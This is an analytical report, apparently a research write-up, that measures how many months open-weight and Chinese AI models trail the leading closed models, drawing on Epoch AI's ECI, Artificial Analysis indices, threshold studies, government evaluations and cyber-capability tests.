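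DeepSeek was well placed to respond. It had published its own reinforcement-learning algorithm in February 2024, seven months before o1-preview, and was finishing a strong base model, V3. Adding reasoning took about ten days of further training. Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP in all. Its estimate for o1 is ten times as high, but that is a guess that assumes OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o.

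DeepSeek had probably lacked the knowledge that reinforcement learning would work so well at this scale. Epoch AI compares such cases to the four-minute mile, because showing that something is possible persuades others to work on it. It also reports a rumour that Anthropic reproduced the technique about two weeks after OpenAI's announcement. Even if that is true, Anthropic did not release its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, until 24 February 2025, 165 days after o1-preview.

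OpenAI had a longer head start than any of these figures suggest. Press reports link o1 to a project called Q*, which OpenAI staff were discussing by November 2023, about 14 months before R1's release.

### Is the interval shrinking?

In every AI case the follower could see that the result was possible. The cases differ in what else it had.

| Leader | Follower | Interval | Knowledge of a method | Computing power | Match |
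|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, May 2020 | Gopher, December 2020 (unpublished) | 7 months | Mostly public | Already had it | Better |
| GPT-3, May 2020 | OPT-175B, May 2022 | 23 months | Mostly public | Much cheaper by then | Comparable |
| AlphaFold 2, November 2020 | RoseTTAFold, June 2021 | 6½ months | Outline only | Needed little | Partial |
| DALL-E 2, April 2022 | Stable Diffusion, August 2022 | 4½ months | Had its own | Came from a sponsor | Roughly similar |
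| GPT-4, March 2023 | Claude 3 Opus, March 2024 | 12 months | Outline only | Had to raise money | Slightly better |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | 16 months | Outline only | Already had much of it | Similar |
| o1-preview, September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 4 months | Outline only | Needed little beyond V3 | Better in mathematics |

Five breakthroughs are too few, and the times to match them too uneven, to establish whether imitation is getting faster. The pattern also depends on which rows we compare. Language models whose weights outsiders could obtain took 23 months to match GPT-3, 16 to match GPT-4 and four to match o1-preview, which looks like a rapid decline. For the same three models, the first rival of any kind took seven, 12 and four months. With AlphaFold 2 and DALL-E 2 included, the time to a first rival falls from 2020 to 2022, nearly triples in 2023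 and falls again in 2024.

These models also took different kinds of work to match. To match GPT-3 or GPT-4, a rival had to pretrain a very large model. To match o1-preview, a rival that already had a good base model only had to add a training stage. DeepSeek did not have to build V3 in the 130 days it took to match o1-preview. V3 roughly equalled GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released seven months earlier, and that gap is probably a better guide to how long it took to match a base model in 2024. The four months for o1-preview therefore don't show that rivals had become three times as fast since GPT-4.

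One part of the interval, the delay before rivals start work, has probably shrunk. In 2020 few companies were training large language models, and even Google was slow to see their value. By 2024 many developers had the staff, chips and software, and were watching OpenAI's releases closely. None of them would now wait more than a year before starting, as Meta did with GPT-3. Once rivals start immediately, the interval can shrink further only if research and training get faster.

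AI developers may not be unusually fast imitators either. If the decline that Agarwal and Gort measured had continued at the same rate after 1986, competitors would have taken about ten months on average to enter a new market by 2022. Extrapolating that far is risky, and the estimate covers only the time to a first competing product of any quality. Even so, it makes the intervals of four to 16 months in AI less surprising.

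### Which cases people remember

All the AI breakthroughs in the table have well-known imitations. That makes them a poor sample for estimating how long a typical lead lasts, because people tell the story of an imitation only after it succeeds, and more often if it was quick. Suppose rivals match five of ten breakthroughs after four, five, six, seven and eight months, and nobody has matched the other five after two years. The average lead is six months if we count only the matched breakthroughs, even though half of the ten leads lasted at least two years.

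Mansfield and colleagues avoided much of this problem by choosing the products first and then checking whether anyone had imitated them, which is how they found 14 with no imitator. An equivalent study of AI would list important results as they appeared and follow each for several years, whether or not anyone matched it. The cases in the table can show that a fast match is possible, but not how often one happens.

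OpenAI's lead with GPT-3 ended when the first rival matched it, but other teams' failures matter for estimating a particular follower's chances. EleutherAI, a group of independent researchers, set out to replicate GPT-3 and had not managed it by late 2022, though it did train a model with 20 billion parameters, about a ninth of GPT-3's size. Rethink Priorities was 85% confident that no university, very small company, independent group or state laboratory had built a comparable model on its own in the two years after GPT-3. Similarly, the 49 months listed for the fission bomb in the Cold War table is how long the fastest follower took, while France took 15 years and China 19.

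Secrecy can make a rival seem to catch up later than it did, and outsiders learn of the earlier match only if the rival decides to publish. DeepMind kept Gopher unpublished for a year, and Anthropic may have had a reasoning model months before its customers did. British government cryptographers discovered the main ideas of public-key encryption in the early 1970s, several years before American academics published them, but Britain did not acknowledge this until 1997.

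## Lags measured on combined capability scores

With a combined capability score, an analyst can compare every well-tested model with the leaders' past scores, not just the models people remember as imitations. But the measured lag depends on which tests go into the score and how close a follower must come to count as having caught up.

### How the ECI works

No single benchmark can track progress over several years, because the best models of 2026 get nearly full marks on many tests from 2023, and the models of 2023 would get almost nothing on the hardest tests of 2026. The ECI links old and new tests using models that have been tested on both.

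The method comes from educational testing, where item response theory lets examiners compare students who sat exams of different difficulty. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) adapted the idea to AI models, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the current formula:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

Here *C* is the model's capability, which is its ECI score. *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, meaning the capability at which a model should score 50%. The slope, *α*, determines how quickly scores rise as capability passes that point. Two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, can have very different slopes:

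| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

The same formula can estimate a model's ECI from its benchmark score. A model that scores 72% on ARC-AGI or 59% on WeirdML should have an ECI of about 150. If each score were five percentage points lower, the ARC-AGI estimate would fall by about 1 ECI point and the WeirdML estimate by about 2.5. A steeper benchmark, such as ARC-AGI, is therefore more informative about models near its difficulty, but it barely distinguishes between models far above or below it.

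Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together and reports a 90% interval for each model. The only data it uses are scores from more than 50 benchmarks. It ignores a model's release date, developer and training computation, so no assumption about steady progress can create a trend. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to get an ECI, which excludes some releases that few people have tested.

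The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130, GPT-5 at 150, and no maximum. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, when the index launched, a gain of 5 points roughly corresponded to a doubling of the length of task that models could complete, measured by how long the task takes a person. A gap of 8 points would then be about a threefold difference in task length. Old scores shift a little whenever new results come in, because Epoch AI refits everything at once.

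### How the Artificial Analysis indices differ

Artificial Analysis itself chooses the tests in its Intelligence Index and their weights, which express a judgement about which skills matter. Raschka describes version 5.0 as nine tests in four equally weighted categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general). scaling01 calculated that agent tasks and short coding problems made up 58% of the index in July 2026, and considers the index a measure of everyday usefulness rather than general ability.

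The Intelligence Index can't go above 100, so a narrowing gap in points may partly reflect that ceiling. To compare the index with the ECI, scaling01 stretched both ends of the index's scale using the inverse of the curve in the formula above. This cut the average conversion error by 37%.

The tests change from one version to the next, so Artificial Analysis has a separate Progress Index for comparisons over time. The firm's *AI Trends* describes this index as an item response theory estimate. Its statistical method is similar to the ECI's, but it uses the firm's own tests.

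### Epoch AI's estimates for open-weight models

In October 2025, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best models of any kind by an average of three months since January 2023. In May 2026, it put the lag at four months for the year so far.

| | October 2025 study | May 2026 study |
|---|---|---|
| Period covered | January 2023 – October 2025 | 1 January – 28 May 2026 |
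| Average lag | 3.5 months before rounding (90% interval 1.1 to 5.3) | 4 months |
| Average gap in score | 7 points (0 to 14) | 8 points (7 to 11) |
| What the lag averages | Time to match each score level | Time behind on each day |

The estimated lag rose from three months to four, but open-weight models may not have fallen further behind. Four months is well inside the first study's interval, and the two studies use different methods. The first averages the time taken to match each capability level, while the newer one averages the lag on each day, which gives a longer lag for the same history. Suppose an open-weight developer releases a model every three months, and each one equals what the leaders had three months before. The time to match each level is always three months, but the daily lag rises from three months on the day of a release to six just before the next one, and averages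 4.5.

Individual lags also vary widely around the average. DeepSeek-V2 took about 14 months to match GPT-4, but Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, was statistically tied with the leader, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, until OpenAI released o1-mini that September.

### Why 8 points became four months

The four-month figure looks too short for the gap in scores. According to Epoch AI, the leaders have gained 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, a gap of 8 points should take

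8 ÷ 14 × 12 = 6.9 months

Most of the difference comes from the study's definition of catching up. For each day, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model and looked for the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better. It tested this by repeatedly resampling the benchmark results and recalculating every score. The open-weight model counted as having plausibly caught up if it beat an earlier leader in at least 5% of these repetitions, so it could count as matching a leader that was probably better.

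Kimi K2.6, the best open-weight model on 28 May, shows how much this can matter. It had a score of 151.6, with a 90% interval of 148.4 to 159.3. Its lag that day depends on the newest leader it counts as matching:

| Newest leader matched | Score | Date a better model replaced it | Lag on 28 May |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro | about 150.5 | 18 November 2025 | 6.3 months |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 153.5 | 11 December 2025 | 5.5 months |
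| GPT-5.2 Pro | 154.2 | 5 February 2026 | 3.7 months |

On scores alone, K2.6 had passed only GPT-5 Pro. Counting a 2.6-point shortfall as a match would shorten the lag by more than two months, and a shortfall of that size is small compared with the uncertainty.

When Epoch AI required the open-weight model to have the higher score, the average lag rose from four months to six. The remaining month is unsurprising, because dividing by 14 treats the leaders' progress as steady when it comes in jumps.

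Six months is the better estimate of the typical lag. Four months is closer to the shortest lag the evidence allows, and noisier benchmarks would make it even shorter, because fewer leaders would be significantly better. Even six months may be too low. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests and that leading companies don't always release their best models.

### Chinese models

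Every model that has led the ECI since 2023 came from the United States. Epoch AI compared American and Chinese models up to December 2025 and found that China's best had been seven months behind on average, with a range of four to 14 months. The longest lag came in May 2024, when a Chinese model first matched GPT-4. No Chinese model in the study had passed OpenAI's o3, which came out in April 2025.

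This study also counts the lag day by day, but it treats two models as equal if their scores are within one point, a much stricter test than the 5% rule. Part of the difference between the seven-month lag for China and the three-month lag for open-weight models comes from these different counting rules. Another part comes from Meta's Llama models, which are American and helped close the open-weight gap in 2024. The two figures therefore don't show that Chinese developers were four months behind other open-weight developers.

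By early 2026 the open-weight and Chinese comparisons covered nearly the same models, since all the leading open-weight models in Epoch AI's table were Chinese. The stricter version of the open-weight lag is six months, close to the Chinese average of seven. But the groups are not identical. Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, released in May 2026, is a closed model, and it scored higher than any open-weight model at the time.

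### Lags on the day of release

Raschka uses the Progress Index and a simpler rule. The lag runs from the first day that a publicly available closed model equalled or beat the open-weight model's score to the day the open-weight model's parameters became public.

| Open-weight model | Lag at release |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days |
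| Amazon Ergo | 175 days |

A follower's lag is smallest on the day it releases a model and grows with each day after that. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 when its weights came out on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level on 1 September. By 3 December the lag was 93 days. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, was already at 368, and the best American open-weight model, Ergo, scored 323.

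These lags show no clear decline, and they change a good deal when measured on a different index. The last column below comes from applying Raschka's rule to Epoch AI's table of ECI scores. Two of the other figures come from *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026), which applies the same rule to version 4.1 of the Intelligence Index.

| Open-weight model | Lag on an Artificial Analysis index | Lag on the ECI |
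|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | 2.3 months (Progress) | 1.1 months |
| DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | 9.8 months (Intelligence) | 3.4 months |
| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 4.3 months (Progress) | 1.1 months |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 3.4 months (Intelligence) | 6.9 months |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | 3.1 months (Progress) | 4.7 months |

The last row assumes that Moonshot published K3's weights on 27 July, 11 days after announcing the model. That date is inferred because it falls 95 days after the release of GPT-5.5, the most likely match for K3 in Raschka's data.

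The ECI gives the shorter lag for the three models from 2024 and early 2025 and the longer lag for the two from 2026. So open-weight models appear to lose ground on the ECI and to hold steady or gain on the other measures. Five releases are too few to settle which is right, and small differences in score can change the lag a lot. Llama 3.1 405B beat GPT-4o on the ECI by less than 0.2 points. If it had fallen just short, its lag would have been 2.3 months on both indices. R1's ECI lag is short because it is counted from o1, which OpenAI had released 34 days earlier. Counted from o1-mini, the strongest model that R1 beat, the lag would be 4.3 months.

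yaroslavvb does find a long-run decline, from a peak of almost ten months with DeepSeek-V3 to between two and 3.5 months in 2026. The early part of that series is its weakest. Version 4.1 of the index uses tests that are hard for the models of 2026, so older models all score near the bottom, where their order is unreliable. The page's method excludes one early model for exactly this reason. On the same index DeepSeek-V3 only equals Claude 3 Opus, whereas on the ECI it is more than 6 points ahead.

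### Kimi K3 as a worked example

Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. But 24 of the 35 tested vision or agent work, and scaling01 found no serious mathematics among them and nothing on cybersecurity or biology. Using combined scores instead, scaling01 estimated the lag in four ways, all counted back from the announcement on 16 July:

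| Score | Method | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index | Nearest US models above and below | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| Intelligence Index | Trend lines | 2.9 months |
| Preliminary ECI | Nearest US models above and below | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| ECI | Trend lines | 6.1 months |

K3 came third on the Intelligence Index, after Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The top US score passed K3's between the releases of Opus 4.8, 49 days (1.6 months) before K3, and Fable 5, 37 days (1.2 months) before K3. Both intervals are short partly because two strong American models came out within twelve days of each other.

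Epoch AI had not yet published an ECI for K3, so scaling01 calculated one from the available benchmarks and got 155.5, with a 90% interval of 153.9 to 158.2. This score fell between those of GPT-5.3 Codex, released 161 days before K3, and GPT-5.4 Pro, released 133 days before K3, which put the lag at 4.4 to 5.3 months. Interpolating between the two models gave 5.3 months, because K3's score was almost the same as that of GPT-5.3 Codex.

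Because of that near-tie, a small change in scores can shift the range. Earlier in July, Epoch AI scored GPT-5.3 Codex at 155.85, a third of a point above scaling01's estimate for K3. With that score, K3 would fall between GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.3 Codex, and the range would become 5.3 to 7.1 months. Epoch AI's later scores support the original range. K3 scored 157.3, about halfway between GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro, and interpolating between those two models gives a lag of 4.9 months.

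The 6.1-month figure comes from lines fitted to each country's record-setting models. scaling01 took the Chinese line's value in mid-July and calculated when the American line had reached the same value. This measures the usual gap between the two countries rather than K3's own position, and scaling01 acknowledges that it could disadvantage K3. Projections of when Chinese models will reach a given score use the same lines.

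The lag estimates of 1.2 and 6.1 months differ mostly because the two indexes use different tests. K3 was among the best models at web design and at writing efficient code for AI chips, and the Intelligence Index weights coding and agent work heavily. On FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics that counts toward the ECI, K3 was behind GPT-5.2 Pro, which was already seven months old.

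The lag also depends on which American models are included. GPT-5.4 Pro is a more expensive version of GPT-5.4 that uses more computing for each answer. Without OpenAI's Pro versions, the first model to score above K3 on the ECI is GPT-5.5, released 84 days before the announcement. That lag of 2.8 months is about the same as the Progress Index lag counted from the same day.

A company choosing a coding assistant could reasonably care most about the shortest of these lags. But the ECI figure of about five months is better supported as a general comparison of what the two countries can build, because it covers a wider range of skills and doesn't depend on weights chosen by hand.

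### How long a leader stays in front

Epoch AI also measured how long each model stayed at the top of the ECI. GPT-4 led for 352 days after its release in March 2023, until Claude 3 Opus passed it. From then until early July 2026, 17 more models took the lead and kept it for a median of about seven weeks. Of these, o1 led the longest, for 98 days.

The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports this as 17 changes of lead and suggests that competition has become much fiercer, but also notes that the jumps between leaders are now smaller. If companies are releasing the same progress in smaller steps, the seven-week figure is weak evidence of how fast rivals imitate each other.

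In Epoch AI's later table, one OpenAI model replaced another in eight of the 17 changes of top model. GPT-5.2 Pro, GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5 Pro led in succession, each for no more than eight weeks, but together they kept OpenAI in front for 180 days. The company's two previous spells at the top lasted 200 and 216 days. OpenAI had the top model about 80% of the time between February 2024, when GPT-4 lost the lead, and June 2026, when Fable 5 was released.

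The steps were also small. The median new leader beat the old one by about 2 points. If the leaders as a group advance at a steady pace, then

time at the top ≈ size of the next step ÷ leaders' pace

At 14 points a year, a two-point gain takes about seven weeks, which is the median stay at the top that Epoch AI found. We would expect such short stays from steady progress and frequent releases, even if the releases all came from one company.

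Many of these steps are smaller than the uncertainty in the scores. Claude 3 Opus ended GPT-4's long lead by scoring only 0.3 points higher. GPT-5.5 Pro led Fable 5 by 161.3 to 161.0 in the July data, but Fable 5 is ahead in the later table. Epoch AI acknowledges that several leads would be longer if only statistically significant changes counted.

A better test of replication is how long each leader went unmatched by any other company. The same table gives these results, grouped by when the leading model came out:

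| Leaders released in | Number of models | Median time until another company matched them | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 (GPT-4) | 1 | 352 days | – |
| 2024 | 6 | 78 days | 38 to 130 days |
| 2025 | 7 | 103 days | 16 to 216 days |
| January to April 2026 | 3 | 96 days | 47 to 112 days |

Rivals took a median of 90 days to match the 16 models that led from 2024 onward, nearly twice the median stay at the top. They matched these models much sooner than they matched GPT-4, but the lag has not kept shrinking since.

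This result also depends on small differences. Grok 4 scored 0.15 points below o3, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.09 points below GPT-5.2 Pro. If we count both as matches, the median for 2025 falls from 103 days to 56, and the overall median from 90 to 78. The yearly medians would then be 78, 56 and 96 days, so they still wouldn't decline steadily.

GPT-4 may have led for a year more because it was so far ahead than because its rivals were slow. Four months after GPT-4's release, Anthropic's best model, Claude 2, was still almost 7 points behind. The best models without reasoning training have gained only about 6 points a year, so that gap was equal to more than a year of progress. At the current pace of 14 points a year, rivals would close the same gap in about six months, even if they had become no better at copying.

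## Lags measured on separate tests and in separate periods

Followers do much better on some tests than on others, and a combined score averages over these differences. Two studies from 2026 look at narrower sets of tests and reach different conclusions about whether the lag is shrinking. In August, Cloutier and colleagues, who write for the research firm SemiAnalysis, divided the record into three periods and found that open-weight models caught up about twice as fast in each period as in the one before. A May study of 17 benchmarks measured how long open-weight models took to reach fixed scores and found that the lag had been growing since January 2025.

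### Three periods, each with its own tests

Cloutier and colleagues think a single long trend would mislead, because benchmarks go out of date. They also think the gap moves in cycles, with a leading company pulling ahead through a research advance until its rivals work out what it did and copy it.

They therefore measured how long an open-weight model took to beat the first leading closed model of each period. For the early period they used school mathematics problems, short programming tasks, trivia and multiple-choice questions. The reasoning tests included the AIME mathematics exam and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of obscure expert-level questions. The agent tests covered command-line work, web research, banking tasks and software engineering. A model's composite score is the equally weighted average of its results, scaled so that the best result of the period is 100.

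| Period | First leader | Open-weight model that passed it | Composite of the open model | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early scaling | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1 405B | 86 | 16.8 months |
| Reasoning | o1 | R1-0528 | 78 | 8.5 months |
| Agents | Claude Opus 4.5 | Kimi K2.6 | 56.3 | 4.8 months |
| Agents | GPT-5.2 | GLM-5.2 | 72.4 | 6 months |

R1-0528 is DeepSeek's May 2025 update of R1. The 16.8 months run from 1 March 2023, when OpenAI first offered GPT-3.5 Turbo to developers.

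Halving 16.8 months twice gives 8.4 and then 4.2. The lag in the reasoning period fits this pattern almost exactly, but the lag in the agent period fits well only if the period starts with Opus 4.5. Cloutier and colleagues chose that model because most experts date the period from it, although GPT-5.2 did better on their tests. Starting with GPT-5.2 makes the final drop in the lag 29% instead of about half.

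The early figure is probably too long. Llama 3.1 405B beat GPT-3.5 Turbo by 86 to 75.7, a margin wide enough that a weaker open-weight model could have passed it first, and other published scores suggest that Llama 3 70B did. In April 2024 Meta reported that Llama 3 70B scored 82% on MMLU, 93% on the school mathematics test and 82% on the programming test. OpenAI had reported 70%, 57% and 48% for GPT-3.5. Developers' own figures are not strictly comparable, and later versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo improved, but the differences are very large. Llama 3 70B came out 13.6 months after GPT-3.5 Turbo.

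An even earlier candidate is Mixtral 8x7B, from the French company Mistral. In December 2023, nine months after GPT-3.5 Turbo was released, Mistral said the model matched or beat GPT-3.5 on most standard benchmarks. Mixtral may have scored lower than GPT-3.5 on a composite that includes trivia, since larger models tend to store more facts. But if it did match GPT-3.5, open-weight models caught up about as fast in the early period as in the reasoning period.

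Choosing a different leader also changes the trend. DeepSeek-V3 took 7.5 months to catch up with GPT-4o, scoring 94.1 to GPT-4o's 95.5 on the early period's tests, which Cloutier and colleagues call a match. The catch-up time had therefore already fallen below the reasoning period's 8.5 months before the catch-up in that period was complete.

The 8.5-month lag may combine one model's release date with another's score. It is counted from 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview, but Cloutier and colleagues may have tested the full o1, which developers could use from 17 December 2024. They put the original R1 12.1 points behind "o1". That gap would be surprising for o1-preview, because R1 far outscored it on AIME and nearly equalled it in science. Counted from 17 December, the lag to R1-0528 is 5.3 months.

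Even without these problems, three periods are very few. Three different numbers in random order will fall steadily one time in six.

### A clock for every score

The May study has many more measurements, about 110 from eight private benchmarks and nine public ones. For most benchmarks, the researchers set a threshold at every five percentage points. The lag is the time between the first closed model crossing a threshold and the first open-weight model crossing it.

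Suppose the best open-weight model on some test has 28%, and a new one released on 1 September scores 45%. It crosses four thresholds at once:

| Threshold | First closed model to cross | Lag | Counts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Model A, 1 December | 9 months | Yes |
| 35% | Model A, 1 December | 9 months | No, same pair of models |
| 40% | Model B, 1 March | 6 months | Yes |
| 45% | Model C, 1 May | 4 months | Yes |

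The three lags average 6.3 months, although the new model is only four months behind on the day it comes out. The older gaps count because they stayed open until that day. Counting them gave Kimi K2.5 a lag of about ten months on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles, although it was not ten months behind the leaders. It also makes the study's averages longer than lags that compare a new model only with the leader it has just matched.

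All three lags in the example are dated to September, when the open-weight model caught up. Dating them to the closed models' releases would bias the trend, because only the quickest matches to recent closed models have happened yet. The newest lags would therefore always look short.

The method is still slow to reflect followers that stop improving, because an average of completed lags leaves out any lag that hasn't ended. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* measured lags in a similar way in mid-2025 on WeirdML, a private benchmark of unusual machine-learning tasks. Eleven months after o1-preview's release, neither R1 nor R1-0528 had matched o1 on it, and newer models from three other Chinese developers had only roughly caught up with DeepSeek. On the same test, Llama 3.1 405B had taken more than a year to match GPT-4.

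Missing data also distorts the lags, because few benchmarks test every important model. The measured lag is too long if nobody tested the first open-weight model to cross the threshold, and too short if nobody tested the first closed one. For each threshold, the researchers asked whether a major untested model would probably have changed the lag significantly, and rejected the measurement if so. An AI model, Claude Opus 4.7, made the initial judgements and recorded its reasons. The researchers overruled some of them, always to accept a measurement that Opus had rejected.

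By this method, open-weight models were 4 to 6 months behind on public benchmarks in May 2026 and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. The lag was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and has grown since on both kinds of test. Counting only Chinese open-weight models gives nearly the same results from July 2024 onward and longer lags before that.

The 110 measurements are not fully independent, because the study counts a pair of models once per benchmark, so the same pair can appear several times. R1 and o1-preview supply several of the January 2025 measurements, each showing a lag of 4.3 months. That low point reflects one release by one unusually well-prepared company. If that release was exceptional, the lag would have risen afterwards just by returning to normal.

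### Why the two studies disagree

On recent models the studies are close. Cloutier and colleagues find 4.8 and 6 months for agents, and the threshold study finds 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks. Both also find long lags in 2023 and 2024. They part over the period in between, and mostly over whether R1 matched OpenAI's first reasoning model:

| Which models count for the reasoning period | Early | Reasoning | Agents |
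|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview's date and R1-0528, as published | 16.8 months | 8.5 months | 4.8 or 6 months |
| Full o1 and R1-0528 | 16.8 months | 5.3 months | 4.8 or 6 months |
| o1-preview and R1 | 16.8 months | 4.3 months | 4.8 or 6 months |

Only in the first row does the lag halve steadily. In the second, it stops falling after the reasoning period, and in the third it rises slightly. Both choices of follower are reasonable. R1 crossed many of the score levels o1-preview had reached, and Raschka also gets 130 days for R1 on a combined score. R1-0528 was the first open-weight model to catch up on the composite Cloutier and colleagues built, but neither model had caught up on WeirdML.

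The three intervals are harder to compare because each period has new tests. Solving a school mathematics problem and repairing a large program are different skills, and rivals may find one easier to copy than the other, so the lag could change just because the tests did. The agent composite also seems to favor Chinese models. It ranks Kimi K3 above Claude Fable 5, which was only five weeks older, whereas K3 was about five months behind on the ECI.

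The threshold study also changes its tests over time, replacing old benchmarks as models approach the maximum score. But its tests overlap, and it doesn't depend on choosing one leader per period, so it is better evidence about the trend since early 2025. It counts against the idea that the lag keeps halving. Its evidence that the lag has grown is weaker, especially on public tests, where a lag of 4 to 6 months in 2026 is not clearly longer than R1's 4.3 months.

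The early part of the study's trend also warrants caution because some scores from 2023 and 2024 come from the developers themselves, who used different procedures. The study's audit found that one independent tester had run every model comparably on only six of the 17 benchmarks, three of them private.

### Why private tests show longer lags

A public benchmark's questions can end up in a model's training data. Developers can also write practice tasks that closely resemble them, and Cloutier and colleagues say this is easy to do with reinforcement learning. Private questions are hard to memorize, but developers can still train a model on the same type of problem.

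Training toward a test shortens the measured lag only if followers do it more than leaders. If both gained equally, the leader would also cross each threshold earlier. The threshold study says followers probably do it more, because the large closed developers have more varied data, get more feedback from paying customers, and depend less on benchmark scores for attention.

The private lag may also be too long. To keep questions secret, testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies that promise not to store data. Those companies sometimes set a model up badly, which lowers its score and is hard to notice. Some private tests are also not fully private. OpenAI had access to part of FrontierMath, and testers run closed models on ARC-AGI through the developers' own services, so those developers could see the questions. Either kind of access could help a closed model cross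 a threshold early.

Luck works in the same direction. The first model to cross a threshold is often one that scored a little above its true level, and testers usually run more closed models than open-weight ones, so a closed model will tend to cross first even if the models are equally good. Suppose each model's true level is just below 60% and each has a one-in-five chance of scoring 60% by luck. The chance that at least one of three closed models reaches 60% is then 1 − 0.8³, or 49%, compared with 20% for a single open-weight model.

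A US government evaluation removes some of these doubts. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 on chips it controlled. It used the settings DeepSeek recommended and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published results to check for faults. CAISI had committed to its tests in advance. It estimated that V4 Pro performed like GPT-5, which was about eight months old. On the tests DeepSeek selected for its own report, V4 Pro looked as good as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old.

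Some of CAISI's results for V4 Pro and Opus 4.6 show where the two sets of tests diverge:

| Test | Skill | Hidden questions? | V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three mathematics contests, average | Mathematics | No | 96% | 94% |
| GPQA Diamond | Science | No | 90% | 91% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software engineering | No | 74% | 79% |
| PortBench | Software engineering | Yes | 44% | 60% |
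| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract reasoning | Mostly | 46% | 63% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking | Based on a public collection | 32% | 46% |

The two software tests are the most informative pair because they cover the same general field. V4 Pro trailed by 5 points on the public test and by 16 on the hidden one. On PortBench, however, models rewrite programs in a different language, so some of the difference could come from the tasks themselves. V4 Pro was also weak on the hacking test, which CAISI adapted from a public collection of challenges, and this suggests that whether a test is hidden is not the only factor.

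CAISI combined the results using a simpler formula related to the ECI's, in which each additional 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, Opus 4.6 should solve it about 75% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%.

CAISI's weighting lengthens the lag somewhat. It weighted five fields equally, so ARC-AGI-2 alone counted as much as all the mathematics tests together, and mathematics was V4 Pro's best field. On the nine tests that CAISI reported, Opus 4.6 leads by about 5 points in a simple average and by nearly 8 when each field counts equally. Weighting fields equally is defensible for judging general ability, but a different weighting could easily have moved the estimate by a month or more.

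CAISI has a stake in the result, since the government's AI Action Plan directs it to compare American models with those of "adversaries". In September 2025 CAISI tested three earlier DeepSeek models on 19 benchmarks, and the Commerce Secretary presented the results as proof that "American AI dominates". The tests showed the same pattern, with the largest gaps in software engineering and hacking, where the best US model solved over 20% more tasks than DeepSeek's best. CAISI didn't give a lag in months for that evaluation.

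The lag may be longer still on real work. The threshold study suggests this because even private benchmarks favour problems with checkable answers, which are also the easiest to train on. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that when Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's work, open-weight models struggled even with the well-defined tasks, which the leading closed models did best. Cloutier and colleagues prefer Fable 5 to Kimi K3 for their daily work despite K3's higher composite score, partly because Anthropic has built better products around its model.

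### Cybersecurity

Cybersecurity has more separate estimates of the lag than any other field, because defenders use the lag in their planning. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests the same cyber skills repeatedly. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) estimates that the lag was 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released from January to September 2025, and 4 to 7 months by July 2026.

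AISI's narrow tasks each test a specific skill, such as finding a flaw in a website. Its "ranges" are simulated computer networks in which a model has to plan and carry out a multi-step attack. One range has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On the narrow tasks, GLM-5.2 matched closed models that were four months old, but on that range it only matched Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months old.

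DeepSeek V4 Pro was five months behind on narrow tasks but more than seven months behind on long attacks. On the range, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months old and had not been a leader in hacking even when it was new. AISI treats its range results as weaker evidence because it has fewer ranges than narrow tasks. A model with enough hacking skill can also stall on a range because it loses track of a long plan.

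| Source | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | Open-weight models of January–September 2025 | 6–10 months |
| The Decoder | 291 hacking tasks, early 2026 | 5.7 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2, narrow tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2, simulated attacks | just under 7 months |
| Lee and Barry | GLM-5.3, combined cyber score, October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| AISI | Kimi K3.1 Pro, new simulated attacks | 5 months |

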